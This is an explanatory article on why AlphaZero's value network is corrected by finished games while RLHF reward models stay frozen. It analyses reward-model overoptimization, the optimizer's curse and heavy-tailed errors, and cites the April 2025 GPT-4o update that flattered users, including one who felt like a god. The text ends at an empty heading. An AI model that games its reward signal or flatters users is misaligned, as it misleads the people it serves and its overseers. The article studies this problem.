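# Value networks corrected by game outcomes and reward models frozen during RLHF

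## What a value network and a reward model each estimate

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring the results of its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Its best-known products include board-game programs and chatbots. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself. Companies tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's opinions of a chatbot's answers into scores.

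AlphaZero and RLHF both use a neural network to evaluate what a program does. AlphaZero's value network predicts from a position how the game will end, and RLHF's reward model estimates how much people would like an answer. These estimates can be wrong, and a program trained to get high scores can drift towards whatever the network overrates. Language models often do this, but reports of AlphaZero-style programs doing it during training are rare. The usual explanation is that finished games keep correcting the value network, while developers freeze the reward model before they train the language model against it, so nothing corrects it after that.

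That may well be right. But it compares two networks that sit in different places in their systems, and seeing this takes some vocabulary.

### Policy, reward, return and value

The policy is the program that acts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a mapping from the history of past actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action. An action is a move in chess and a token (a word or a piece of one) in a language model. For a language model, the history is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far.

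A reward is the number that arrives after an action. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The value of a situation is the return to expect from it, on average, if the policy goes on acting as it does now.

In chess every reward is zero until the last move, so with γ = 1 the return is the game's result, scored as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If a policy plays many games from the same position and wins 60%, draws 30% and loses 10%, the value of that position is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A stronger policy might average 0.9 from the same position against the same opponent. The value of a position therefore depends on the policy, even though the reward for checkmate is the same for every policy.

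### Predicting a result that the rules settle

AlphaZero's network takes in a board position s and gives out a probability for each move together with a single number v. (The "value network" is, strictly, one output of a shared network.) Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, define v as an estimate of the expected outcome z from that position, v ≈ E[z | s], where the rules of the game set z at −1, 0 or +1. Part of the training consists of shrinking the squared error

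(z − v)²

over positions from the program's games against itself. Averaged over many games, this error is smallest when v equals the mean of z, which in the example above is 0.5. If the network puts a position at 0.9 and the game ends in a loss, the error is (−1 − 0.9)² = 3.61, and the next update pulls v down.

A value network can be badly wrong about a position, but playing the game to the end gives a result to check its estimate against, with no dispute over what counts as right. One game is only a single noisy sample of the average outcome the network estimates, and it bears only on positions like those that came up in it.

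### Learning a substitute for the scoring rule

Most tasks have no such rule. Leike and colleagues start by noting that Atari games have a score and board games have a winner, while answering emails and running a business have nothing comparable. They propose that a reward model learn *what* to achieve from a user's feedback, and that an agent separately learn *how* to achieve it by reinforcement learning.

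Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, obtained it by showing people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari player, and asking which was better. With text, a labeller sees a prompt x and two responses. Call the preferred one a and the other b. The reward model r gives each response a number, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the gap between the numbers into a probability:

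P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts r to minimize the preference loss

L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) ]

where E is the average over the dataset of labelled comparisons. A comparison in which the model has the preferred response one point ahead adds 0.31 to the loss before averaging. With the preferred response one point behind, it adds 1.31.

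The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), therefore shifted the scores so that the labellers' own sample answers averaged zero. A more serious problem is that the loss measures agreement with labels, and labellers disagree with each other. InstructGPT's labellers had passed a screening test, but they agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. Reward models that OpenAI fitted to some of the labellers predicted the choices of the rest about 70% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that they agreed with each other on the best of four texts about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Chess arbiters disagree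 far less often about who has been checkmated.

Using the preference score directly as the reward is a convention. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) does this, but says there is "no good reason" to do so beyond precedent and simplicity. It suggests in a footnote that a heavier penalty for bad behaviour might work better.

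### The objective in RLHF

With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy, classically with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that moves the policy in many small, limited steps towards higher reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model this way to summarize Reddit posts, with the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

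Here x is the prompt, y is a response that the current policy π has written, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for it. π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to that response, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the same model gave to it before reinforcement learning began. The number β sets the weight of the second term. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point, so PPO is in effect maximizing

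E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

If the policy now writes a response twenty times as often as the starting model did, the log ratio is about 3. With β at 0.05, the usual setting in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the penalty is 0.15 points. Anthropic's 2022 team set β to 0.001, which reduces the penalty to 0.003 points, and suspected that they didn't need the penalty at all.

Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also used it to keep the text coherent in their style tasks, where labellers judged only the style. The penalty gives no information about whether the reward model is right in any of these uses. Two responses with the same log ratio receive the same penalty, even if one is excellent and the other is a bad response that the reward model scores highly.

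### Which part corresponds to which

In Stiennon and colleagues' set-up, the reward model scores only whole summaries, and there is no discounting. Producing a response is then like playing a game, with many moves and one score at the end. In RLHF the reward model supplies that score, as the rules do in chess.

RLHF has a counterpart to AlphaZero's value network too, and it is a different network. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a critic (also called a value model or value function). *Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes it as an estimate of the expected value of an unfinished response under the current policy, which training fits by squared error to the return that the response actually earned. The two losses match almost symbol for symbol:

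- AlphaZero's value network: (z − v)², where z comes from the rules.
- PPO's critic: (R − V)², where V is the critic's prediction and R comes from the reward model, less the KL penalty.

AlphaZero uses its value network v while searching for a move, whereas PPO uses its critic mainly as a baseline for judging whether a response did better than expected. But both networks learn from data the current policy produces and keep learning as long as the policy does. RLHF therefore already has a learned evaluator that is corrected frequently, so frequent correction alone does not distinguish AlphaZero from RLHF.

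In RLHF, the critic is corrected toward the reward model's scores, so it learns the reward model's mistakes too. Suppose that the reward model overrates long answers by two points. A well-trained critic will learn to predict those two extra points for any answer that is getting long, and its measured error will shrink as it does so. Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT team both started with a critic that was a copy of the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model partway through PPO and resets the critic whenever the reward model changes, presumably because a critic fitted to the old scores would predict the wrong thing.

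The chess equivalent of a gamed reward model would be a program with a learned referee, a network that guesses from spectators' votes who has won. AlphaZero's clean record is little evidence of how that program would perform. This does not refute the usual explanation, since AlphaZero's search prefers moves that lead to high v and can therefore steer towards positions that v overrates until game results correct v. But AlphaZero has two protections that standard RLHF lacks, because its evaluator keeps changing and the changes are based on actual game results.

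### Proxy score, gold score and overoptimization

The proxy score is the score that training increases, and the gold score is the one researchers treat as the truth when they judge the result. In a game, the value estimate v can serve as the proxy and the outcome z as the gold, and z takes no extra work to obtain. In RLHF, the reward model gives the proxy score, and the gold score has to come from another source, such as a new round of human judgements. Controlled experiments often use a larger reward model in place of people. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and trained proxies with 70 and 160 million.

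Overoptimization occurs when further training raises the proxy score while the gold score stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones by the same measure. With overoptimization, the proxy score improves even on new prompts, but it no longer tracks the goal.

His example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and rolled back on 28 April. Its training had used a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which served as the proxy. The updated chatbot endorsed nearly anything, including one user's feeling of being both a god and a prophet. Offline benchmarks had looked good, and trial users had preferred the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt off, and their unease was the closest thing to a gold score, but none of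 the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy.

### Three practices called "online"

Authors use the word "online" both for practices that correct the reward model during training and for one that leaves it unchanged, so it is harder than it should be to look up whether anything corrects a reward model during training.

In much of the recent literature, "online" describes where the text comes from. In online training, the policy writes fresh responses and a frozen reward model scores them, while offline training uses a fixed set of responses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. *Humanline* (2025) likewise defines online on-policy alignment as training on samples from the policy, whether a learned reward model or a factual checker labels them. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*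 (2024) reports a clear advantage for fresh sampling. Yet Swamy and colleagues point out that sampling from the policy cannot create new information about what people prefer. They trace the advantage to problems where learning to judge an answer is simpler than learning to write one, so the reward model narrows down the policies worth searching. If they are right, experiments in which online training beats offline training are not evidence for correcting reward models, because the reward models in those experiments stayed frozen.

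Other papers use "online" to mean retraining between rounds. Anthropic's 2022 team trained the best policy they could, had people compare its responses, mixed those comparisons with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They planned to repeat this indefinitely and called it "iterated online RLHF", acknowledging that their use of "online" was unconventional. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had also alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining, but they called this the *offline* setting. The 2024 survey *RLHF Deciphered* treats "Iterated-RLHF" and "Online-RLHF" as the same thing. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest labels and calls this practice periodic RLHF. Its version retrains both networks from their initial weights after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons.

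In the strictest usage, which Leike and colleagues follow, "online" means that the reward model changes while the policy is being trained. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, labelling, reward fitting and policy training all ran at the same time. Ziegler and colleagues fitted their reward model before the first of two million training episodes and refitted it 19 times during training, pausing the policy whenever the labellers fell behind. Asghari and colleagues use "online RLHF" for a method that adjusts both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 comparisons.

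*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) presents a method that updates the reward model during policy training, using the policy's responses and the reward model's own scores for them, without new human labels. This may produce a better reward model, but it doesn't involve correction by someone who has read the responses.

Using separate names avoids most of the confusion. "On-policy sampling" can refer to generating fresh text while the reward model stays frozen, "iterated RLHF" to retraining the reward model between rounds, and "online reward update" to changing the reward model during a run.

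### Where the correction comes from and whether it keeps up

Self-play and standard RLHF differ in both the source and the timing of the correcting signal, so comparing them cannot show which difference protects AlphaZero. Cases that share only one of these features with self-play are more informative. A value network trained on a fixed archive of finished games learns only from true results, but it gets none from the positions that a newer policy reaches. Iterated RLHF periodically collects new labels as the policy changes, but those labels still come from people, who may make the same mistake every round. Updating the reward model online from fresh human labels is the same kind of case, with less time between corrections.

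| Correcting signal | Correction follows the current policy | Correction stops |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Self-play, as in AlphaZero | Learning from fixed game records |
| Learned or human judgement | Iterated RLHF | Standard RLHF with a frozen reward model |

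## How self-play games correct AlphaZero's value network

AlphaZero repeatedly plays games against itself, using its network to look ahead, and then trains the network on those games, which improves the look-ahead in the next ones. The network starts with random weights, so its first value estimates are nearly useless, yet they influence every move. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this process for nine hours and 44 million games. An error in the value network could in principle compound throughout training, because the program tends to choose moves that lead to positions the network rates highly.

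### Choosing a move by search

To choose a move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. In training, each search consists of 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, give the selection rule. At each position s on the way down, the simulation takes the move a with the largest

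Q(s, a) + c_puct P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after playing a. P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave to a when the search added s to the tree. N(s) counts the simulations that have passed through s, and N(s, a) counts those that then played a. The constant c_puct sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

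Suppose 100 simulations have passed through s and c_puct is 1. Move A has Q = 0.30, P = 0.6 and 80 visits, so its total is 0.30 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.37. Move B has Q = 0.10, P = 0.3 and 9 visits, so its total is 0.10 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.40. The next simulation tries B, although A has the higher Q so far. More visits will shrink B's bonus, and unless they also raise its Q, the search will go back to A.

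When a simulation reaches a new position, the network outputs a value v and a set of move probabilities. The search then averages v into the Q of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. If the new position ends the game, the search uses the game's actual score instead of the network's value.

After the last simulation, the search returns π, the share of visits that each move received. A move with 480 of the 800 visits gets 0.6. In a match AlphaZero plays the most visited move, but in training it draws moves at random from π, so it sometimes plays a move with fewer visits. Trudeau and Bowling describe this sampling as limited to the first few moves of a game. AlphaZero also mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the root of each search, so that it occasionally tries even unpromising moves.

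### From a finished game to an update

The program plays both sides until the game ends and the rules fix the result z. Games of chess or shogi that run too long count as draws. Each position in the game then goes into a replay buffer, a store of recent games, together with its π and with z from the point of view of the player to move. Training draws random batches of positions from the buffer, 4,096 at a time, and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

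l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error between the result and the value estimate. The second compares π with p, the network's own move probabilities, and is smallest when the two match. With two legal moves and π = (0.6, 0.4), this term is 0.98 if the network outputs (0.9, 0.1) and 0.67 if it outputs (0.6, 0.4). The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant c. It discourages large weights and does not depend on the game.

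Only the first term of the loss contains the game's result. The second term trains the policy to copy the search, which favors moves that lead to high v. If v overrates a position, the second term therefore trains the policy to play toward it, and the correction to v has to come from the first term.

### What happens to an overrated position

Suppose the network rates a position at +0.6 for White, but with current play White wins only 30% of games from there and loses the rest. The mean result is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each game move the rating a tenth of the way towards its result:

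v ← v + 0.1(z − v)

On average, the gap between v and −0.4 then shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with every game. It starts at 1.0, so the expected rating after n games is

−0.4 + 0.9ⁿ

which is about −0.05 after 10 games and −0.28 after 20. An individual run is much bumpier. A loss in the first game takes the rating from 0.6 to 0.44, whereas a win takes it up to 0.64. Even after hundreds of games it would keep wandering around −0.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A smaller step would steady the rating but slow the correction.

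When the value network overrates a position, the search chooses it more often, which produces the games that correct the rating. If White's best alternative is rated +0.1, the search steers White towards the position rated +0.6, and each game played from there tends to lower that rating. A frozen score would stay at +0.6 after any number of games. The policy would keep choosing the position and losing 70% of the time, with a proxy score of +0.6 and a gold score of −0.4.

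This mechanism may stop correcting the rating well before it is accurate. After seven games the expected rating is about 0.08, below the alternative's 0.1, so White will mostly play the alternative. The rating is still almost half a point too high, but the policy no longer exploits the error. For this reason, errors in rarely visited positions can survive training, and attacks on Go programs exploit them.

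Self-play corrects overrated positions more reliably than underrated ones. If the network gives −0.6 to a position that is really worth +0.4, the search avoids it, and games reach it only occasionally, through sampling and noise. Overrating is the error that matters for exploitation, since a policy gains nothing from heading towards positions that its evaluator underrates.

### Four sources of correction

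The rule that scores finished games is the most obvious source of correction. Although the value network influences which moves the program plays, it does not affect whether the final position counts as checkmate.

Search can correct an estimate before the program plays a move. If a forced mate lies within the tree, some simulations reach it and receive the score set by the rules, which can outweigh v. In the opening, few simulations reach the end of a game, so the search relies on averaging. Silver and colleagues warn that a neural network "may also introduce spurious approximation errors" and argue that these tend to cancel when MCTS averages over many positions. By contrast, the alpha-beta search used in conventional chess engines assumes the best move at every turn and so carries the largest errors up to the root. Averaging only helps, though, with errors that differ from position to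 position. If v overrates all positions with some shared pattern by 0.3, their average is also 0.3 too high.

The opponent is another check on v. When White heads for a position that v overrates for White, Black searches for replies, and a good reply wins games for Black. In self-play, Black uses the same network and starts with the same misjudgement, so it has to find the reply through search or exploration. Thomas Anthony, who had developed a similar algorithm called Expert Iteration, suggested how this might work in a Reddit discussion with DeepMind's David Silver about AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go. Without look-ahead, he suggested, a policy learns to reach positions that its opponent plays badly, and only later discovers that they were good only for that reason. With look-ahead, the search tends to find the better replies before the network has learned to aim for those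 positions. This was his best explanation, and he had not tested it directly.

Finally, new games keep replacing old ones. AlphaGo Zero trained on its latest 500,000 games. Each iteration added 25,000 games and dropped the oldest 25,000, so the whole set was replaced every 20 iterations. Anthony ruled out this gradual replacement as the reason training was so stable, because training seemed just as stable when his group rebuilt the dataset from scratch in every iteration. His test doesn't show what would happen with no replacement at all.

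Unlike AlphaZero, RLHF with a frozen reward model has no rule that scores a finished response, no search that can reach an outcome scored by such a rule, and no opponent that benefits from the reward model's errors. Only part of its training data is replaced, since the critic learns from new responses while the comparisons used to train the reward model stay the same. Iterated RLHF adds new comparisons, but people still label them.

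AlphaZero has all four sources, so we can't tell from its success how much each contributes. There is some evidence that fresh games with true results were not enough. Silver said in the Reddit discussion that the team's first attempts to learn purely from self-play were "quite unstable", and he credited search with making AlphaGo Zero's training stable. The writer Gwern Branwen objected there that the AlphaGo Zero paper had no experiment testing whether training became unstable without search. That objection seems fair. We learn from Silver's answer what his team tried, but not how much of the stability came from search.

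### The overfitted value network of 2016

The original AlphaGo learned values differently. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy to predict moves in 30 million positions from human games on the KGS Go server. They then improved it by reinforcement learning in games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Finally, they fitted the value network to the results of games that the improved policy had played against itself. The published procedure did not use AlphaGo's later games to train the value network further.

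Their first attempt at a value network had used whole human games from KGS, and it overfitted badly:

| Data for the value network | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Self-play, one position from each game | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The errors are mean squared differences between the predicted and actual results. When the network was trained on human games, its test error was almost twice its training error, but the two were nearly equal when it was trained on self-play games.

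Silver, Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to how they sampled positions. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so the network could memorize the results of games. They therefore collected 30 million positions, each from a separate game, which was practical because self-play could produce as many games as they needed. They credit the sampling, but the players changed at the same time. The test errors also come from different kinds of games, 0.37 from human games and 0.234 from self-play, and human games may be harder to predict.

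The self-play dataset was itself fixed once generated. The value network's low test error on this dataset shows that it generalized to new positions from the same policy's games. The test error doesn't measure accuracy on the other kinds of positions that AlphaGo's search could reach.

AlphaZero went back to training on positions from whole games, apparently without the same trouble. The amount of data probably helped. Training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion samples, which is about 65 for each of its 44 million chess games. Silver, Huang and colleagues estimate that a chess game lasts about 80 moves, counting both players' moves. At that length, training would have used each position less than once on average, giving the network little opportunity to memorize results.

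AlphaGo also had a safeguard that AlphaZero later dropped. When its search reached a new position, it used the value network and also played the game out to the end with a fast, weak policy, then scored the final position by the rules. It combined the two as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

where z is here the result of that quick game. Equal weights (λ = 0.5) worked best and won at least 95% of games against the other variants. The quick games were crude evidence, but their scores did not depend on the value network.

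### AlphaGo's "delusions"

The version of AlphaGo that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 still made serious errors of judgement. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver* episode, Silver recalls that in about one game in five, AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a misunderstanding of the position that lasted for tens of moves. From that rate, he correctly predicted that AlphaGo would win the match 4–1. In the game it lost, AlphaGo evaluated its position as winning until Lee played a brilliant sequence mid-game, and then its evaluation fell sharply.

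Silver traced the delusions to the human data, the search and the algorithm. His remedy was more reinforcement learning. The program has to play out a misjudged position and lose so that training can correct its estimate. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, beat the earlier version by 100 games to 0.

*Playing With, and Against, Computers*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the team had collected 100 positions that AlphaGo misjudged. By the end of training, AlphaZero evaluated all 100 correctly without any special training on them. When the team restarted the algorithm from new random weights, it corrected the same misjudgments in roughly the same order.

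This is probably the closest thing to a direct observation of the correction that the usual explanation relies on. But it comes from an interview, and the developer says AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo in more than the number of training iterations. The test set also favours AlphaZero because its positions were chosen from those AlphaGo got wrong. It can show that AlphaZero has lost AlphaGo's delusions, but not whether it has acquired others.

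Silver agreed on the podcast that correcting one error opens up new ones. One reason is that the network uses the same weights for every position, so an update that lowers one rating shifts others too. He argued that progress continues anyway, because a program that could store a separate value for every position would eventually reach optimal play. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, so no real program can do this, and Silver told the Reddit audience that "there will always be weaknesses".

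### What the result of a game measures

The result z is the outcome of a game played by the program as it was at the time. In the worked example, White may have a forced win from the overrated position that the current program cannot find. Lowering the rating from +0.6 to −0.4 would then move it further from the position's value under perfect play, +1, but make it a better forecast of the program's own results. The forecast matters more for preventing exploitation, because a policy can't keep choosing a position for a win it never gets.

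The game outcome z is out of date even as a forecast of current play, because older versions of the program played many of the games in the buffer. If the buffer holds 20 iterations of games, the average game is about ten iterations old, and the current, stronger program might win from positions that the older version lost.

Exploration adds a bias that more games do not remove. Training games include random moves that the program would not play in a match, so v learns to expect them. Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, built a small example of how much this can matter. A player moves along a corridor and can leave it at any step, upwards for a reward of 0 or downwards for −1. Walking to the far end earns 0.1, so the best policy always goes forward. Now suppose that exploration sends the player downwards 5% of the time at each of eight steps. The player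 reaches the end in 66% of attempts, and the average reward is

0.66 × 0.1 − 0.34 × 1 ≈ −0.27

which makes it look better to leave at once for 0. The estimate is right about the exploring player and wrong about one who doesn't explore.

In one experiment, a version of AlphaZero with a table in place of a network played 40,000 rounds in a corridor designed to penalize exploration. When trained on final results, it reached a state near the far end just 14 times and did not learn to walk forward from every state. When trained on a "greedy target", it reached that state 540 times and learned to walk forward from every state. The greedy target is the value estimate found by following the search's most visited moves, which leaves out exploratory moves. Chess is presumably less extreme, but the experiment shows that training on true outcomes and fresh data can still leave a good option underrated.

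The result is also a very noisy label. In the worked example, every result is +1 or −1 while the mean is −0.4, and it takes about 84 independent games to get the standard error down to 0.1. All the positions in a game receive the same z, so one game doesn't provide independent evidence about each of them. If White plays well for 50 moves, then blunders on a random exploratory move and loses, training labels all the earlier positions as lost for White. Trudeau and Bowling note that a full self-play match yields only a single noisy value target. They started some games from positions saved from earlier ones, which made the games shorter and the results more numerous. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, their method learned more from the same amount of training than standard AlphaZero did.

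### MuZero and targets that contain estimates

A program can reduce the noise by bootstrapping, which means training v on a later estimate as well as on the result. Willemsen and colleagues tried three such targets in Connect-Four and in Breakthrough, a board game where players race pieces across the board. The first was the average value that the search computed for the position, the second was the value after the search's preferred move, and the third was the greedy target from the corridor. Programs trained on each target learned faster than standard AlphaZero and ended up stronger, with little difference among the three. So AlphaZero-style training can work without using z as the target. It still needs the rules, which the search in these experiments used to score the finished positions it reached.

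MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, searches with a learned model of how the game responds to moves instead of the game's rules, so it has to predict even the finished positions inside its search. It still matched AlphaZero's superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi. Silver says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the feedback MuZero receives from outside is whether it won or lost a completed board game, or its score in an Atari game.

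In board games MuZero trains its value estimates on the final result, as AlphaZero does. In Atari games, which can go on for a very long time, it uses a bootstrapped target:

target = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿv′

Here u₁ to uₙ are the actual rewards from the game over the next n steps, γ is the discount factor, and v′ is the search's estimate of the value of the position n steps later. The network's errors can enter the target through v′, so the target comes partly from the network it is supposed to correct.

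Real results still matter because they can correct an error that all the estimates share. Suppose a game has no rewards before the end, γ = 1, and every estimate is too high by the same amount e. For most positions, v′ is also too high by e, so the estimate matches its target and training doesn't correct the error. For the last n positions, the target extends to the end of the game and contains only the real result. Training removes e there first, then from the positions up to n steps earlier, and so on back to the start. With n = 10 and a game of 100 steps, this takes about ten rounds. If no game ever finished, e could remain forever. A discount below 1 also shrinks e a little at each step, but the remaining values still depend on the game's rewards.

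Trudeau and Bowling describe a variant called MuZero Reanalyze, which searches positions from earlier games again with the latest model and trains on the new values. The targets improve as the model does, without any new play. But the search relies on the model to predict what follows a move that has never been played, so an error in that prediction can persist until the move is played in a real game.

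## What theory predicts for fixed and retrained evaluators

An evaluator can be right on average and still mislead a policy that acts on its scores, because the option with the highest score tends to be overrated as well as good. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decision analysis. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes the estimate will, on average, get 0.85 less than they expect.

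The optimizer's curse affects both value networks and reward models. The harm it does depends on the kind of error, and new labels may reduce that harm, depending on where they come from.

### Picking the best of many candidates

Let V be the true quality of a response and X the evaluator's error, so that the score is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent standard normal variables. If a policy writes 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages 2.50, of which half (1.25) is true quality and half is error. With 1,000 responses, the top score averages 4.58, and half of it is still error.

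The gap between proxy score and gold score has grown from 1.25 to 2.29, but the gold score has grown by just as much, so a widening gap alone does not show overoptimization. A noisier evaluator slows progress without reversing it. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, the best of 1,000 would have a true quality of only about 1.0, which is still higher than the 0.56 for the best of 16.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which in this example means halving every score. The 4.58 becomes 2.29 and the disappointment disappears. But halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the policy still picks the same response. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others and so are reduced more. The curse also matters less when the options' true values differ a lot. Smith and Winkler later found an error in their simulation, but this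 pattern held in their 2007 correction.

Measuring the chosen response again also removes the disappointment. The second measurement has its own error, which did not affect the choice, so on average it gives 2.29. In self-play, finishing the game provides this second measurement, but a frozen reward model would score the response 4.58 every time.

### Errors that stop or reverse the gain

True quality can stop improving if the error is occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the scores of the starting model's responses are heavy-tailed, a policy can have both an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

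For example, if the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, the starting model produces a response with an error above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that does this once in a hundred responses, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward-model score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting model. If it instead produces responses with errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, it gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Nearly all of its responses are the same as before, so the gold score hardly changes.

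The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. They can't exist if scores are bounded. AlphaZero's value network predicts a result between −1 and +1, so it can't overrate a position by more than 2. A reward model's scores are unbounded unless developers clip them.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. When Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores were roughly normally distributed. The team then searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, but heavy tails don't seem to be the usual cause of overoptimization.

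They think the more likely cause is that error and quality depend on each other. They proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. In their counterexample for dependent errors, true quality is standard normal. The evaluator scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but when quality lies between −1 and 1, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the evaluator is unbiased by the usual standard.

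If we keep only responses that score above a threshold, their average true quality is 0.74 at a threshold of 1, 0.57 at 2, and 0.32 at 4. It falls because truly excellent responses are rare, so most of the responses that pass a high threshold are mediocre ones whose errors happened to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0 as the threshold rises, but average quality actually approaches 1, because the better mediocre responses pass a very high threshold more often. Still, with independent normal errors, raising the threshold would have increased average quality indefinitely.

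A simple correlation between quality and error wouldn't produce this decline. If the two are jointly normal, the expected quality at score u is a fixed multiple of u, and the multiple is negative only if the reward model already tends to score worse responses higher. For a reward model that does well on its labelled data, the decline therefore requires the relation between score and quality to change, either at the highest scores or among responses that are rare in that data.

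### Rare in the labels, common in the output

Suppose flattering answers make up 0.1% of the labelled data, and the reward model overrates them by 3 points but scores everything else perfectly. Its mean squared error on the labelled data is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, which looks good. Training then shifts the policy until half of its answers are flattering. The mean squared error on the policy's output is now 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, which is 500 times as large, although the reward model hasn't changed.

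The factor of 500 is a coverage ratio, which is how often the policy produces a kind of response divided by how often that kind appears in the data. The KL penalty limits such ratios only loosely. Raising flattery from 0.1% to 50% of the output, with everything else in its old proportions, produces a KL divergence of about 2.8 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.14 points, while the policy's average score rises by 1.5.

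Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned coverage into a guarantee for RLHF with a frozen reward model. In simplified form, the policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

C √ε

where ε is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's responses. C is the largest coverage ratio of any policy within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the starting model, and R is the largest score that the reward model can give.

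With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that distance is 40 nats. A policy that always gives one response, to which the starting model assigned a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, is within that distance and has a coverage ratio of about 2 × 10¹⁷. With a ratio that large, the guarantee still holds but is too weak to be useful. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C can grow exponentially and assume that it is reasonably small. They mainly wanted to compare RLHF with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO needs the data to cover every policy, not just those near the starting model. RLHF does better in this comparison because its policy trains on fresh, unlabeled samples.

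Labelling a new batch of answers from the current policy lowers the coverage ratio. Half the answers in that batch are flattering, so the ratio drops from 500 to 1. If developers mix old and new data equally, the ratio is about 2, and it can't exceed 2 for any response because half the data comes from the policy. Wolf and colleagues give this as the reason for retraining between rounds. The reward model's training data then covers the current policy's output again, but only until the policy changes.

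### Guarantees from labelling what the learner does

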